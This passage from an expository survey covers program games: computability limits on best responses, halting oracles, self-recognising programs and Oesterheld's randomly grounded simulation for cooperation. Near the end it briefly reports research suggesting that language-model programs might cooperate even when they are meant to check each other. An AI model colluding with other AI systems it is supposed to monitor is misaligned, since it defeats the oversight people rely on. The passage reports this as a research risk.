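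The same method settles every finite two-player game. A player has a machine that always best responds if the player's default is a best response to the other player's default, or if one of the player's actions is a best response to everything. Otherwise no such machine exists, because for any move the machine might output, a spoiler can choose a reply to which that move is not a best response. If the machine runs forever, both players get their defaults, and the player's default is not a best response to the other's. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that prints "defect" always best responds, whatever the defaults are.

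In Rubinstein's game, the spoiler sometimes harms itself. Against a candidate that plays a, it plays b and gets a payoff of 2, although a would give it 3. If player 1 could be sure that player 2 would never accept a lower payoff in this way, it could print "a" and always be right. This raises the question of whether the impossibility disappears when all the players are rational.

Anderlini proved that no Turing machine always plays correctly given its opponent's choice, and that a similar result holds even when every opponent is an optimiser. He attributed this to the fact that no machine can always decide whether another player is rational. Canning (1992), in *Rationality, Computability, and Nash Equilibrium*, restricted the games as well as the opponents. He showed that in a natural class of solvable games, a program can act rationally against opponents who use rational algorithms, and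 the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Rational play is also possible on many other domains of games and opponents, but no single algorithm is rational on all of them. A programmer therefore has to know, or guess, what kind of opponent to expect before writing the program.

### Opponents that never read the player's program

The spoiler needs to read the other player's program. But in a repeated game, where players see only each other's past moves, an opponent can be just as hard to play well against without reading any program.

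Economists had often modelled players of repeated games as finite automata, machines with fixed memory. Every finite automaton has a best response that another finite automaton can play, but finding it may take a more powerful machine. In *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, Nachbar and Zame (1996) asked whether using Turing machines instead would solve this problem, and found a different one. In many repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, some strategies that a Turing machine can play have no best response that a Turing machine can play.

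Nachbar and Zame assumed that players discount later rounds. In *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies*, Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) studied players who care about their average payoff over infinitely many rounds. Knoblauch had earlier settled this case for the prisoner's dilemma. One of Dargaj and Simonsen's constructions for that game works as follows.

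Player 2 cooperates as long as player 1 does, and defects forever once player 1 defects. Rounds 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are exceptions, in which player 2 tests player 1. Test n concerns the nth program in a fixed list, run with the number n as its input:

- If the program halts with output 0, player 1 must cooperate in that round.
- If it halts with any other output, player 1 must defect.
- If it never halts, either move is acceptable.

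Player 2 usually doesn't know the right answer during a test, so after each round it runs the programs from past tests a little longer. If one of them halts and shows that an earlier answer was wrong, player 2 defects in every later round. This takes a finite amount of work per round, so an ordinary program can play the strategy.

A player 1 that passed every test and cooperated in the other rounds would average 2, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. But no program can pass every test. Suppose a program S did. We could then write a program that takes n, calculates S's move in test n, and outputs 1 if S cooperates and 0 if S defects. This new program has some number k in the list. If S cooperates in test k, program k outputs 1, so S should have defected. If S defects, program k outputs 0, so S should have cooperated. Either way, S fails test k. Player 2 eventually discovers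 the mistake, and from then on S gets at most 1 per round. So every program averages at most 1, while an uncomputable strategy averages 2.

Dargaj and Simonsen also found that a player with at least two actions can face such an opponent exactly when its highest possible payoff is more than the best it can get against the other player's most damaging action. In the prisoner's dilemma these payoffs are 3 and 1. In matching pennies both are 1, because a player that knows the next move can always win. A program can therefore best respond to any computable strategy in repeated matching pennies by calculating the strategy's next move in each round. When programs read each other and play only once, by contrast, matching pennies is the difficult game, while the prisoner's dilemma has a simple best response.

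Even without an opponent, a program can't always choose the better of two actions. Suppose action a has payoff 0. Action b has payoff 2⁻ᵏ if the nth program, run on n, halts after k steps with output 0, −2⁻ᵏ if it halts after k steps with any other output, and 0 if it never halts. A program can calculate b's payoff to any desired precision by running the nth program for enough steps. But a program that chose the better action for every n could also pass all of player 2's tests, so no such program exists.

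Prasad (2009), in *The rationality/computability trade-off in finite games*, proved that if the payoffs are computable, there is always an equilibrium in which everyone uses a computable strategy, but no algorithm can find an equilibrium for every game. Best responses may be uncomputable too. Both problems disappear if small errors are acceptable. In the example with a and b, a player willing to lose a thousandth of a point can run the nth program for ten steps and, if it hasn't halted, choose either action. This tolerance would not help against Rubinstein's spoiler, which makes every candidate lose at least one full point.

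Rubinstein himself doubts that these theorems matter much for bounded rationality, the study of decision makers with limited ability to reason. He thinks the interesting difficulties come from simpler limits on time, the size of the machine, and what a player can calculate and observe. The repeated game partly supports this view, because a wrong answer might go undiscovered for longer than any real contest lasts. However, Dargaj and Simonsen report a result by Fortnow and Whang that no computable response is optimal against some strategies that run in polynomial time, the usual standard for an efficient program. The spoiler is also very short, and it beats a program that prints "a" within a few steps.

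### Choosing a program instead of an action

The spoiler also casts doubt on whether best responding is the right standard. Against it, a program that prints "a" scores 1, and no program scores more. This program fails Rubinstein's test because the spoiler plays b against it, and c would have scored 2 against b. But if the program had printed "c", the spoiler would have played a, and the program would have scored 0. Only a player who could change its action without changing the program that the spoiler reads could play the best response.

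Rubinstein therefore also considers a game in which the players choose machines. A player is then rational if no other machine would have earned more against the other player's machine. Under this definition, mutual cooperation can be rational in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players submit the self-recognising program, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, each gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching.

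R. Preston McAfee described such a program in an unpublished paper in 1984, and Howard found the same result independently. Howard printed a working version in BASIC, with 18 lines of instructions followed by the same 18 lines stored as data. The program compares the opponent's text with the stored lines twice, once as instructions and once as data.

He imagined a tournament in which every program plays every other program once. If five copies of his self-recognising program meet five programs that always defect, each defector gets 1 from each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recogniser gets 2 from each of the four other copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. A few defectors could not invade a population of self-recognisers, because nobody would cooperate with them.

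Howard replied to the objection that two copies of a program are really one player and so face no dilemma. He said the programs could compare only the subroutines they use for the prisoner's dilemma and differ in everything else. He added that two different programs could each recognise the other without recognising themselves. Binmore, whose idea of readable players Howard had borrowed, still considered cooperation in this game irrational.

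Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave the idea its usual name and extended it to other games. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. His programs only compare texts and contain no loops, so they always halt and need no default actions. Each one outputs a set of probabilities, and the random draw happens afterwards. This protects Holmes, because Moriarty can learn his mixed strategy by reading his program, but not the result of the draw.

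His main result is a folk theorem, which is economists' name for a theorem showing that a wide range of payoffs can occur in equilibrium. Call a player's threat value the most it can get when the other side tries to keep its payoff as low as possible. Any pair of strategies that gives both players at least their threat values is the outcome of some program equilibrium. To prove this for two players, let both submit the same text, which lists each player's agreed strategy and a punishment for each player. Each program plays its agreed strategy if the other player's text is identical to its own, and the punishment otherwise. A player who changes its program then gets at most its threat value, so it has no reason to change. No equilibrium can give a player less than its threat value, because in a two-player game each player can guarantee that value with a fixed mixed strategy.

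In the prisoner's dilemma the threat value is 1. If the row player cooperates with probability p and the column player with probability q, the row player expects 1 + 2q − p and the column player expects 1 + 2p − q. Mutual cooperation gives each player 2. But if the agreed text makes the column player always cooperate and the row player cooperate half the time, the row player expects 2.5 and the column player expects 1. This is also an equilibrium, because the column player can't get more than 1 by deviating. The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but it doesn't give the players a reason to expect it.

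Self-recognition does not help the players in matching pennies. Each player's threat value is 0.5 and the payoffs always add up to 1, so the only equilibrium payoff is 0.5 each.

### Why matching text is fragile

Howard noted that adding a few spaces to a line of his program, and to the stored copy of that line, produces a different program that also recognises itself. The two programs behave alike but defect against each other. Differences in spacing could split a population into many groups that cooperate internally and defect against everyone else. Cooper and colleagues call Tennenholtz's equilibria "very brittle" for this reason.

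Programmers who can talk beforehand could agree to write the same program text. Without that agreement, two people who both want mutual cooperation would probably write different programs that defect against each other.

Some of these differences are easy to remove. A program could delete spaces and rename variables in a standard way before comparing texts. Ideally it would compare behavior instead of text, but no program can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave the same. If one could, we could use it to find out whether a program P halts on an input x. We would write a second program that runs P on x and then prints "cooperate", and compare it with a program that loops forever. The two behave the same exactly when P never halts on x, so the comparison would solve the halting problem. Therefore, any test program that always finishes and never accepts a program that behaves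 differently must reject some that behave the same.

A less ambitious approach is to recognise a wider family of programs. Nakayama, in *Kinship-Recognition and Self-Sacrifice in Prisoners' Dilemma*, proved that a program can recognise similar programs as well as exact copies, which allows more pairs to cooperate. A program belongs to the family if it recognises other members. This definition is circular, but the mathematics of self-reference permits it. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, also looked for a more robust replacement for the exact-copy program. His program runs its opponent and avoids the endless loop by sometimes stopping at random.

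## Whether a halting oracle or infinitely many steps would help

Ordinary programs fail against some opponents partly because they can't tell whether a simulation will ever end. A halting oracle would remove this obstacle. Turing introduced oracles in his 1938 doctoral thesis, where he imagined machines that could consult one in a single step. He didn't say how an oracle would work, except that "it cannot be a machine".

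Suppose one player has a halting oracle and the other is an ordinary program. Let `halts(p, q)` ask the oracle whether program p stops when it reads the text of q. The first player can then use this program in any finite game:

```
def oracle_player(opponent):
    move = opponent_default
    if halts(opponent, oracle_player):
        move = run(opponent, oracle_player)
    return best_response(move)
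```

If the opponent halts, the player can safely simulate it and best respond to the result. If the opponent never halts, or halts with a meaningless output, the player best responds to the opponent's default, which counts as its move. Rubinstein's responder needed suitable defaults because it ran forever whenever its opponent did. `oracle_player` always halts, so it works with any defaults.

`oracle_player` even plays a best response against the spoiler, the short program that defeats every ordinary candidate in Rubinstein's three-action game. The spoiler tries to run `oracle_player` but can't carry out the `halts` line because it has no oracle. If the simulation stalls there forever, the spoiler's default b counts, and `oracle_player` plays c for a payoff of 2. If the simulation stops with an error, the spoiler plays a, and `oracle_player` predicts this and also plays a, for a payoff of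 3.

A machine that could complete infinitely many steps could solve the halting problem without an oracle. In *Accelerating Turing Machines*, Copeland describes a machine that performs each step in half the time of the previous one, so it finishes infinitely many steps in twice the time of the first. It simulates an ordinary program and sounds a hooter if the program halts. If the hooter hasn't sounded by the end of that time, the program never halts.

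Copeland argues that nobody has found a contradiction in the idea of endless calculation, which Lewis and Richardson thought impossible even in principle. In *Infinite time Turing machines*, Hamkins describes a proposal from relativity theory in which a mathematician boards a rocket that keeps accelerating towards the speed of light, while students on Earth, and later their own students, search for a number with some property. If the rocket accelerates fast enough, a finite time on board corresponds to an infinite time on Earth. The students send a signal if they find the number, so if no signal arrives, the mathematician knows that no such number exists.

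### When both players have the oracle

Now give the opponent the same oracle. Its program may contain the `halts` instruction, so it is no longer an ordinary program, and the oracle is not guaranteed to be right about it. A player might still hope to combine the oracle's answers about ordinary programs into a correct answer about an oracle program. The diagonal argument rules out any general method:

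1. Suppose there is an oracle program K that reads any oracle program p and any input x, always stops, and correctly reports whether p halts on x.
2. Write a program g that reads p and calls K to find out whether p halts on its own text. If K reports that p halts, g loops forever. If K reports that p never halts, g stops.
3. Apart from the call to K, g uses only ordinary instructions. K needs only the oracle and ordinary instructions, so g is also an oracle program, and K must be right about it.
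4. Run g on its own text. It does the opposite of whatever K reports, so K is wrong either way and cannot exist.

Turing gave this argument for a closely related question, whether an oracle machine prints infinitely many digits.

The argument doesn't show that the halting oracle itself is impossible. Suppose g called the oracle directly instead of calling K. Copeland's oracle answers "no" about any text that is not an ordinary program, so it would answer "no" about g, and g would stop. This would not contradict the oracle's answer, because "no" means only that g is not an ordinary program that halts, which is true.

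Under the same convention, two copies of `oracle_player` can play matching pennies without looping. Suppose both defaults are heads. Each player queries the oracle on whether the other halts, gets "no", and best responds to heads, so the matcher plays heads and the mismatcher plays tails. Both programs finish quickly, but the matcher loses because it responded to heads and its opponent played tails.

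*Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) considers a weaker oracle that answers questions about programs that can call it. If a program halts, the oracle must report its output. If the program loops, the oracle may give either answer. This fails too, because a program can query the oracle for its own output and return the opposite. That program always halts, so the oracle must report its output correctly, but either answer would be wrong.

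### The ladder of oracles

We could add a second, stronger oracle that decides whether programs with the first oracle halt. Programs that use the second oracle then have a halting problem of their own, which would take a third oracle to solve, and so on:

| Level | What the player's program can use | Opponents it can always predict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary instructions | No complete level |
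| 1 | An oracle for level 0 | All of level 0 |
| 2 | An oracle for levels 0 and 1 | All of levels 0 and 1 |
| 3 | An oracle for levels 0 to 2 | All of levels 0 to 2 |

As Demski and Garrabrant put it, no machines in this hierarchy "have answers about their own type". The four-step argument does not depend on which questions the oracle answers, so it applies at every level. Some programs on a machine's own level are still easy to predict, such as a level 2 program that ignores its oracles and prints "heads". But two players could each predict every program of the other's kind only if each were on a higher level than the other, which is impossible. Similarly, two players with time limits would each need more time than the other.

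Hamkins studies machines that are stronger than every level in the table. They run through steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, reach a "limit" stage after all of these, and then continue through further steps and limits. These machines can decide any statement of elementary number theory, such as whether infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, by checking every case and then reading the result. But some of their computations never halt either, and Hamkins uses the diagonal argument to prove that no machine of this kind can always determine which ones halt.

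### Completing infinitely many simulations

The diagonal argument concerns methods that must work against every opponent, so it does not settle whether one particular pair, the two penny programs, could finish simulating each other given infinitely many steps. A machine that kept accelerating could start all of their nested simulations in a finite time. But each simulation has to wait for the result of the next, and there is no last one, so none of them ever returns a result.

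The philosopher James Thomson raised a similar problem in 1954 with a lamp that someone switches on and off infinitely many times within two minutes. He argued that the lamp could be neither on nor off at the end. According to Copeland, Paul Benacerraf replied that the instructions specify the lamp's state only before the two minutes are up, so either final state is consistent with them. Thomson later called his argument "worthless".

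Hamkins's machines therefore need an extra rule for what the tape holds at a limit. If a cell has stopped changing, it keeps its value. If it has switched between 0 and 1 infinitely many times, it becomes 1. Hamkins notes that choosing 0 instead would give an equivalent model of computation.

We can use such a machine to follow the reasoning of the penny players through infinitely many rounds. Write heads as 1 and tails as 0, guess that both players show heads, and in each round replace both guesses with the best responses to them:

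| Round | Matcher | Mismatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Heads | Heads |
| 1 | Heads | Tails |
| 2 | Tails | Tails |
| 3 | Tails | Heads |
| 4 | Heads | Heads |

The guesses repeat every four rounds and never settle. At the limit both cells become 1, so both players show heads. But the mismatcher's best response to heads is tails, so the cycle starts again in the next round. If the limit rule set both cells to 0 instead, both players would show tails, and the cycle would start from there. The machine therefore hasn't reached a fixed point even after infinitely many steps.

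The two copiers in the prisoner's dilemma have the opposite problem, because mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both fixed points. If we start with either guess, it never changes. If we guess that one cooperates and the other defects, they swap moves forever, and the limit rule gives both of them whichever move we labeled 1. The result depends on our first guess or our notation, neither of which is part of the programs.

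### Loops with no answer, one answer or many

Sentences that refer to their own truth behave like Ismael's questions about a predictor's own answer. The liar sentence, "This sentence is false", cannot consistently be true or false, while the truth-teller, "This sentence is true", can consistently be either.

Two sentences can form the same kind of loop as two programs. *Self-Reference and Paradox* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a postcard whose front reads "the sentence on the back side is true" and whose back reads "the sentence on the front side is false". The front works like the matcher, which copies, and the back like the mismatcher, which reverses. There is no consistent way to label both sentences true or false. If each side instead read "the sentence on the other side is true", the card would resemble the two copiers, and the sentences could be both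 true or both false.

Some loops have exactly one consistent answer. *The Revision Theory of Truth* (1995), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example with three sentences:

- A: "B is true or C is true."
- B: "A is true."
- C: "A is not true."

Repeated revision soon makes A and B true and C false, whatever values we guess first. Two best responders in the prisoner's dilemma settle even faster, because both defect after one round regardless of the first guess.

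Whether an ordinary program halts may be too hard to compute, but it has a definite answer, and a strong enough oracle could supply it. With the two copiers, however, we already know everything about both programs, and this knowledge is consistent with two answers about what they should predict about each other. More computing power can't help, because there is no further fact to discover. For the penny programs, no definite answer is consistent.

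Both pairs of programs run forever, so running them doesn't reveal which problem each pair has. Fitting (1994), in *A Theory of Truth that prefers falsehood*, notes a similar limitation in Saul Kripke's theory of truth, which allows sentences to be neither true nor false. The solution that assigns the fewest truth values in that theory gives none to the liar or the truth-teller, although the liar can't have one and the truth-teller could have either.

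Fitting also explores a rule that makes sentences false whenever possible, on the grounds that nothing supports the truth-teller except itself. The liar still gets no ordinary truth value under this rule. He points out that a rule that makes sentences true whenever possible would work just as well mathematically. A similar rule could select mutual defection or mutual cooperation for the copiers, but it would be an addition to the problem, much like Rubinstein's default actions.

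### Why probabilities always allow an answer

If predictions and strategies can be probabilities, the penny players have a consistent answer, the equilibrium in which each shows heads half the time. To see that this is also a fixed point, let p be the probability that the matcher shows heads, and replace p with the matcher's best response to the mismatcher's best response. Any p below one half becomes 1 and any p above one half becomes 0, so only one half can remain unchanged.

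A graph with the old p on the horizontal axis and the new p on the vertical axis shows why allowing mixtures produces a fixed point. Fixed points lie on the diagonal, where the two values are equal. With definite moves, the graph has only two points, (0, 1) and (1, 0), and neither is on the diagonal. With mixtures, the graph runs along the top until the old p reaches one half, drops straight down, and continues along the bottom. Because this graph has no gaps, it must cross the diagonal.

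John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The proof extends this idea to any finite number of players and actions. Take a list of strategies, one per player, and replace each strategy with all the best responses to the others. We need a list that is among its own replacements. Three facts guarantee that one exists:

- Every player always has a best response, because a finite set of actions has at least one with the highest expected payoff.
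- If several actions tie for best, every mixture of them is also a best response. This fills the gaps where a player would otherwise jump from one action to another.
- Expected payoffs change gradually as the probabilities change. If a strategy stays a best response while the other players' strategies approach some limit, it is also a best response at the limit, so the graph has no missing points.

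Kakutani's fixed-point theorem implies that, under these conditions, some list of strategies is among its own best responses, which makes it a Nash equilibrium. The game has to be finite for this to work. If two players each name a whole number and the higher number wins, there is no equilibrium, because whatever number one player names, the other can name a higher one.

Nash's theorem shows that a consistent prediction exists, but not how the players can reach it. Demski and Garrabrant point out that programs that can flip coins still loop forever if each runs the other to predict it.

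There may also be several equilibria. Suppose both players in the penny game were matchers, so that each got 1 if the sides agreed and 0 otherwise. They could both show heads, both show tails, or both randomise equally, and the last gives each an average of only 0.5. If one player settled on the heads equilibrium and the other on tails, both would get 0, although each had found a fixed point. With the copiers, if each copies the other's probability of cooperating, any probability they share is consistent.

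Fallenstein and colleagues use a more general version of Kakutani's theorem to prove that reflective oracles exist. These oracles do not settle which equilibrium the players reach either, because for every equilibrium of a game, there is a reflective oracle that leads the players to it.

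## Simulation that stops at random

Programs that can flip coins still loop forever if each runs the other before every move. Oesterheld's program for the prisoner's dilemma uses chance to decide whether to run the opponent at all. With a small probability ε (epsilon), it cooperates immediately. Otherwise it runs the opponent on its own code and copies the result:

```
def grounded(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
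        return "cooperate"
    return run(opponent, grounded)
```

`random()` draws a new number between 0 and 1 on each call. Without the draw, this program would be the copier that runs forever against itself.

### Why the simulation ends

When two of these programs meet, each call starts another with probability 1 − ε. The chance that a chain of calls goes beyond n levels is (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the chain ends with probability 1. If ε is 0.05, fewer than 1% of chains go beyond 100 levels.

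The average number of levels is the sum of the chances of reaching each one, 1 + (1 − ε) + (1 − ε)² + …, which equals 1/ε. At ε = 0.05, that is 20 levels. The first is the real program, so it sets off 19 nested simulations on average.

The last call in the chain returns "cooperate", and every earlier call copies it. The two real programs run separate chains, usually of different lengths, but both always cooperate.

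Only one player needs the stopping rule. If `grounded` meets a plain copier, every second call in the chain can end it, and both players cooperate. But if the opponent loops for a reason other than mutual simulation, `grounded` simulates it with probability 1 − ε and then never halts.

### How small ε has to be

A program that always defects gets 3 when `grounded` cooperates without simulating it, and 1 otherwise. It averages 3ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 2ε, which is 1.1 at ε = 0.05. A second copy of `grounded` would get 2, so constant defection does better only if ε is above one half.

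More complicated programs do no better. Suppose a program defects with probability d against `grounded`. The simulation runs the same program on the same input, so it also defects with probability d, and `grounded` defects with overall probability (1 − ε)d. In this prisoner's dilemma, defecting adds 1 to a player's own payoff and takes 2 from the other player. The deviating player therefore averages 2 + d − 2(1 − ε)d, or 2 − (1 − 2ε)d. This never exceeds 2 when ε is at most one half, so no program that halts can gain by deviating, and mutual cooperation is an equilibrium.

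| ε | Average levels between two copies | Payoff of a constant defector | Payoff of `grounded` against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 1.20 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1.10 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1.02 | 0.99 |

A smaller ε leaves less to exploit but makes the simulation longer. Filan (2026), in *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, called this a little wasteful, since the programs only call each other back and forth. Oesterheld agreed and suggested that a compiler could recognise the pattern, draw the number of levels at random and skip the calls.

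### Comparison with matching source text

`grounded` responds only to what the opponent does, so differences in spacing or wording don't affect it as they would a text-matching program. Oesterheld's later *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) states that two versions with different values of ε still cooperate in equilibrium. `grounded` also cooperates with some programs that search for proofs about their opponents.

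In exchange for this robustness, `grounded` does slightly worse against defectors. In Howard's tournament, replacing the five self-recognisers with copies of `grounded` at ε = 0.05 would lower the cooperators' scores from 13 to 12.75 and raise the defectors' from 9 to 9.5.

`grounded` also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although defecting would earn 3 instead of 2. Oesterheld doubts that this is a mistake when someone who understands the game wrote the opponent. That person might have chosen at random between an unconditional cooperator and a program that tests how its opponents treat unconditional cooperators. A program that exploits unconditional cooperators would fail that test.

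### Borrowing strategies from repeated games

`grounded` resembles tit for tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. Stopping at random corresponds to the first round, and the simulated opponent's move corresponds to the previous move. Oesterheld converted other repeated-game strategies into programs in the same way, provided they react only to the opponent's last move.

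The same conversion works for matching pennies. Let both programs show heads with probability ε, and otherwise run the opponent and play the winning reply. If the matcher shows heads with probability m and the mismatcher with probability n, then:

- m = ε + (1 − ε)n
- n = ε + (1 − ε)(1 − m)

At ε = 0.05, m is about 0.526 and n is about 0.501, close to the equilibrium in which both are one half. Either player would gain less than a thousandth of a point by submitting a different program. The players' replies to each other repeat every four rounds, so a chain that stops at a random point ends on heads about as often as on tails.

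However, each prediction is right only about half the time, because the simulated opponent and the real one make separate random draws. A player that could reproduce the real opponent's draws would win nearly every game.

### Three or more players

With two opponents, the obvious extension is to simulate both unless the random draw ends the call. Each call then starts 2(1 − ε) new calls on average, so if ε is below one half, calls multiply faster than they end. Cooper and colleagues calculated how often such a program halts. Let h be the probability that a call eventually finishes. A call finishes if it stops at once or if both of its simulations finish, so h = ε + (1 − ε)h². The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε), and h is the smaller one. At ε = 0.05, the program halts only about 5% of the time.

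In some games with more than two players, each program needs to simulate only one of the others. Consider a three-player prisoner's dilemma in which a cooperator gives every player 1, including itself, while a defector keeps 2 for itself. Each program cooperates outright with probability ε, and otherwise picks one of the others at random, simulates it and copies its move. If one player instead defects with probability q, each of the others defects with probability q(1 − ε)/(1 + ε). That player gains 1 by defecting but loses 1 for each other player who defects as a result, so cooperation is an equilibrium when ε is at most one third.

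This fails when the punishment depends on who defected first. In another of their games, players 2 and 3 can each give everyone 3 or keep 8, and player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. A player who defects by keeping the 8 gains 5. Player 1's fine and the other player's retaliation each reduce the defector's payoff by 3, so both are needed to deter defection. But if player 1 simulates only player 2 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected first or was retaliating against player 3.

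### A shared source of random numbers

Cooper and colleagues solved this by making all the simulations stop together. Every program reads the same random sequence, for example 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02, and so on. With ε = 0.05, it proceeds as follows:

1. It counts the entries before the first one below ε. Here there are three, so the program treats the real game as round 4 of an imaginary repeated game.
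2. It simulates all the players, including itself, on the sequence with one, two and three entries removed. These simulations play rounds 3, 2 and 1.
3. It chooses its move in response to everything that happened in those rounds.

Every branch ends at the same entry, 0.02, so the programs halt with probability 1 with any number of players. But the number of calls grows so fast that the average running time is infinite for small ε. Most calls are duplicates, though, so a program that stores and reuses results has a finite average running time.

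Programs can now use a player's whole history, including who defected first. Cooper and colleagues proved that, if ε is small enough, these programs can sustain any achievable combination of payoffs that gives every player more than its threat value. To do so, the programs must punish the use of private random numbers.

The players must also agree on more than `grounded` required. Filan pointed out that the world has many public sources of randomness, and it isn't obvious which one a stranger's program will use. If the programs use different values of ε, they still halt, but their simulations no longer correspond to a single repeated game.

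### What simulation cannot sustain without shared randomness

If no shared sequence exists, each program can pass its own random numbers to the programs it simulates. They still halt, but each player now watches a different imaginary game. Cooper and colleagues show how this can prevent cooperation with a game about three pirates who have 30 gold pieces. Each pirate can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

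- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two pirates hire lawyers, the defectors get 14 each and the others nothing. If all three defect, only pirates 1 and 2 get 14.
- If two or more hire lawyers, everyone gets 9.
- A single lawyer can't stop a defector. If nobody defects, a pirate who hires the only lawyer gets 9 and the others get 10.

Suppose all three programs normally cooperate, but pirate 1 submits one that defects with probability 3/4. Her program makes this choice using a random number that stays the same throughout each simulation. So when another pirate simulates her, she defects either in every round or in none, and at least a quarter of the time the pirate sees no defection. Whether one pirate detects her is independent of whether the other does, and of what she really does.

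Even if each of them detects her three quarters of the time, neither punishment deters her:

| Pirate 1's real move | Her payoff if the others defect on detecting her | Her payoff if they hire lawyers on detecting her |
|---|---|---|
| Defects (probability 3/4) | 14 | 9 × 9/16 + 14 × 7/16 ≈ 11.19 |
| Cooperates (probability 1/4) | 10 × 1/16 ≈ 0.63 | 9 × 9/16 + 10 × 7/16 ≈ 9.44 |
| Average | 10.66 | 10.75 |

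Mixing the two punishments doesn't help either, so pirate 1 always gets more than the 10 she would get by cooperating. With shared randomness, the other two would detect her together and both hire lawyers, leaving her with 9.

Cooper and colleagues proved that, without shared randomness, programs that use their opponents' code only by running it cannot sustain full cooperation among the pirates. Text-matching programs can, because they detect any change in pirate 1's program before play begins.

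The problem disappears when each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action, because it then doesn't matter whether punishments coincide. The prisoner's dilemma in this report's payoff table and the game with fines both have this form. In the game with fines, players without shared randomness can sustain cooperation if ε is below one sixth.

Running several simulations can also help. Suppose player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who then receives $6 and either returns $4 or keeps everything. If player 1 simulates player 2 once and sends the money only if the simulated player 2 returns $4, player 2 does best by returning $4 three quarters of the time, earning $2.25 on average. If player 1 runs two independent simulations and sends the money only if player 2 returns $4 in both, player 2 does best by always returning $4, earning $2. There is no loop because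 player 2's program never simulates player 1.

### When only one player can simulate

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), by Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, avoids recursion by letting only one player simulate the other, with a deduction from that player's payoff for doing so. How much the simulation helps depends on whether it reveals the other player's exact move or only the probability of each move.

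*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a loan. Alice can lend $100,000 to Bob, whose program then either shares the profit, so that each makes $20,000, or steals the money. Alice refuses to lend if she can't simulate the program.

Suppose Alice can pay $2,000 to learn exactly what Bob's program will do. In equilibrium, Bob has a 2% chance of submitting a program that steals, and Alice simulates the program 80% of the time and otherwise lends without checking. Alice's average payoff is $17,600 and Bob's is $20,000.

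If the simulation reveals only probabilities, Bob can submit a program that shares just over 83% of the time, which makes lending barely worthwhile. Alice can't recover the $2,000, so she has no reason to simulate and refuses the loan again. Simulation becomes useful again if she can also lend on safer but less profitable terms, because Bob then has to share about 88% of the time to get the full loan.

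### Recursive joint simulation

Kovarik and colleagues studied a device that shows both players a simulation of their own game before they move. A single simulation doesn't lead to cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who see it know that they are real and that nobody will react to their move, so they defect.

In recursive joint simulation, the simulated players also watch a simulation, and so on. Each time the device tries to start a simulation, it fails with some probability r, such as 1%. Only the real players' moves affect the payoffs, but no player can tell whether it is real.

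Suppose both players cooperate unless a simulation has shown a defection. With probability r, a player who defects is real and gets 3. Otherwise the players at every level above see the defection and defect too, so the payoff is 1. The expected payoff from defecting is therefore 1 + 2r, the same formula as for a defector against `grounded`, and cooperation is again an equilibrium if r is at most one half.

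Kovarik and colleagues proved that this set-up is equivalent to a repeated game that continues after each round with probability p = 1 − r. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real game to the last. Players receive payoffs from every round of the repeated game, but only from the last round in joint simulation. Round t + 1 takes place with probability pᵗ and is the last with probability pᵗ(1 − p), so each round has the same relative weight in the expected payoffs of both games.

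Joint simulation therefore allows the same wide range of equilibria as repeated games, including unfair ones. For example, one player could threaten to defect forever unless the other accepts being exploited whenever the number of simulations is divisible by ten.

A known maximum number of simulations would prevent cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Players who have seen the maximum know they are real, so they defect. Players one level down then have nothing to lose by defecting, and the same reasoning applies at every level below.

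The players must also be unable to tell a simulation from the real game. Kovarik and colleagues think this is easy when, for example, a trusted third party runs two programs that only choose amounts to donate to a charity. It would be much harder if the programs had to pay through real bank accounts, because the simulation would need convincing copies of the banks' systems.

### More recent work

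Researchers have since studied program games with more realistic players and less information. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) examines language models that write programs to play against each other. Duclaux and colleagues gave each program only a probability distribution over the programs its opponent might be. In their prisoner's dilemma experiments, more accurate information led to more cooperation, both in equilibrium and when more successful programs became more common over time. They regard this as a risk, because the cooperating programs could be AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

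In Filan's interview, Oesterheld said that researchers still lacked a full description of what simulation can achieve without shared randomness, even for two players.

### What the stopping rule decides

Two copies of `grounded` cooperate because their programmers wrote "cooperate" in the line that ends the simulation. If both had written "defect" there, the programs would still copy each other but would always defect, so simulation alone doesn't determine whether they cooperate.

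If one programmer writes "cooperate" and the other "defect", with ε = 0.05, the first program cooperates about 51% of the time and the second about 49%. The action in each run depends only on whose stopping rule ends the chain. The programmers' choice of action matters less in matching pennies, where replacing heads with tails in both programs would only change the matcher's chance of showing heads from 53% to 47%.

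Random stopping therefore works best when the programmer already knows which outcome to aim for. The last program in the chain cooperates without simulating its opponent, and the rest copy it, so no program independently determines that its opponent will cooperate.

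## Proving what the opponent will do instead of simulating it

It is possible to find out what a program does without running it. Drescher's weak predictor predicted the strong agent's choice by reading the agent's program, and players in a program game can do the same by looking for proofs about each other.

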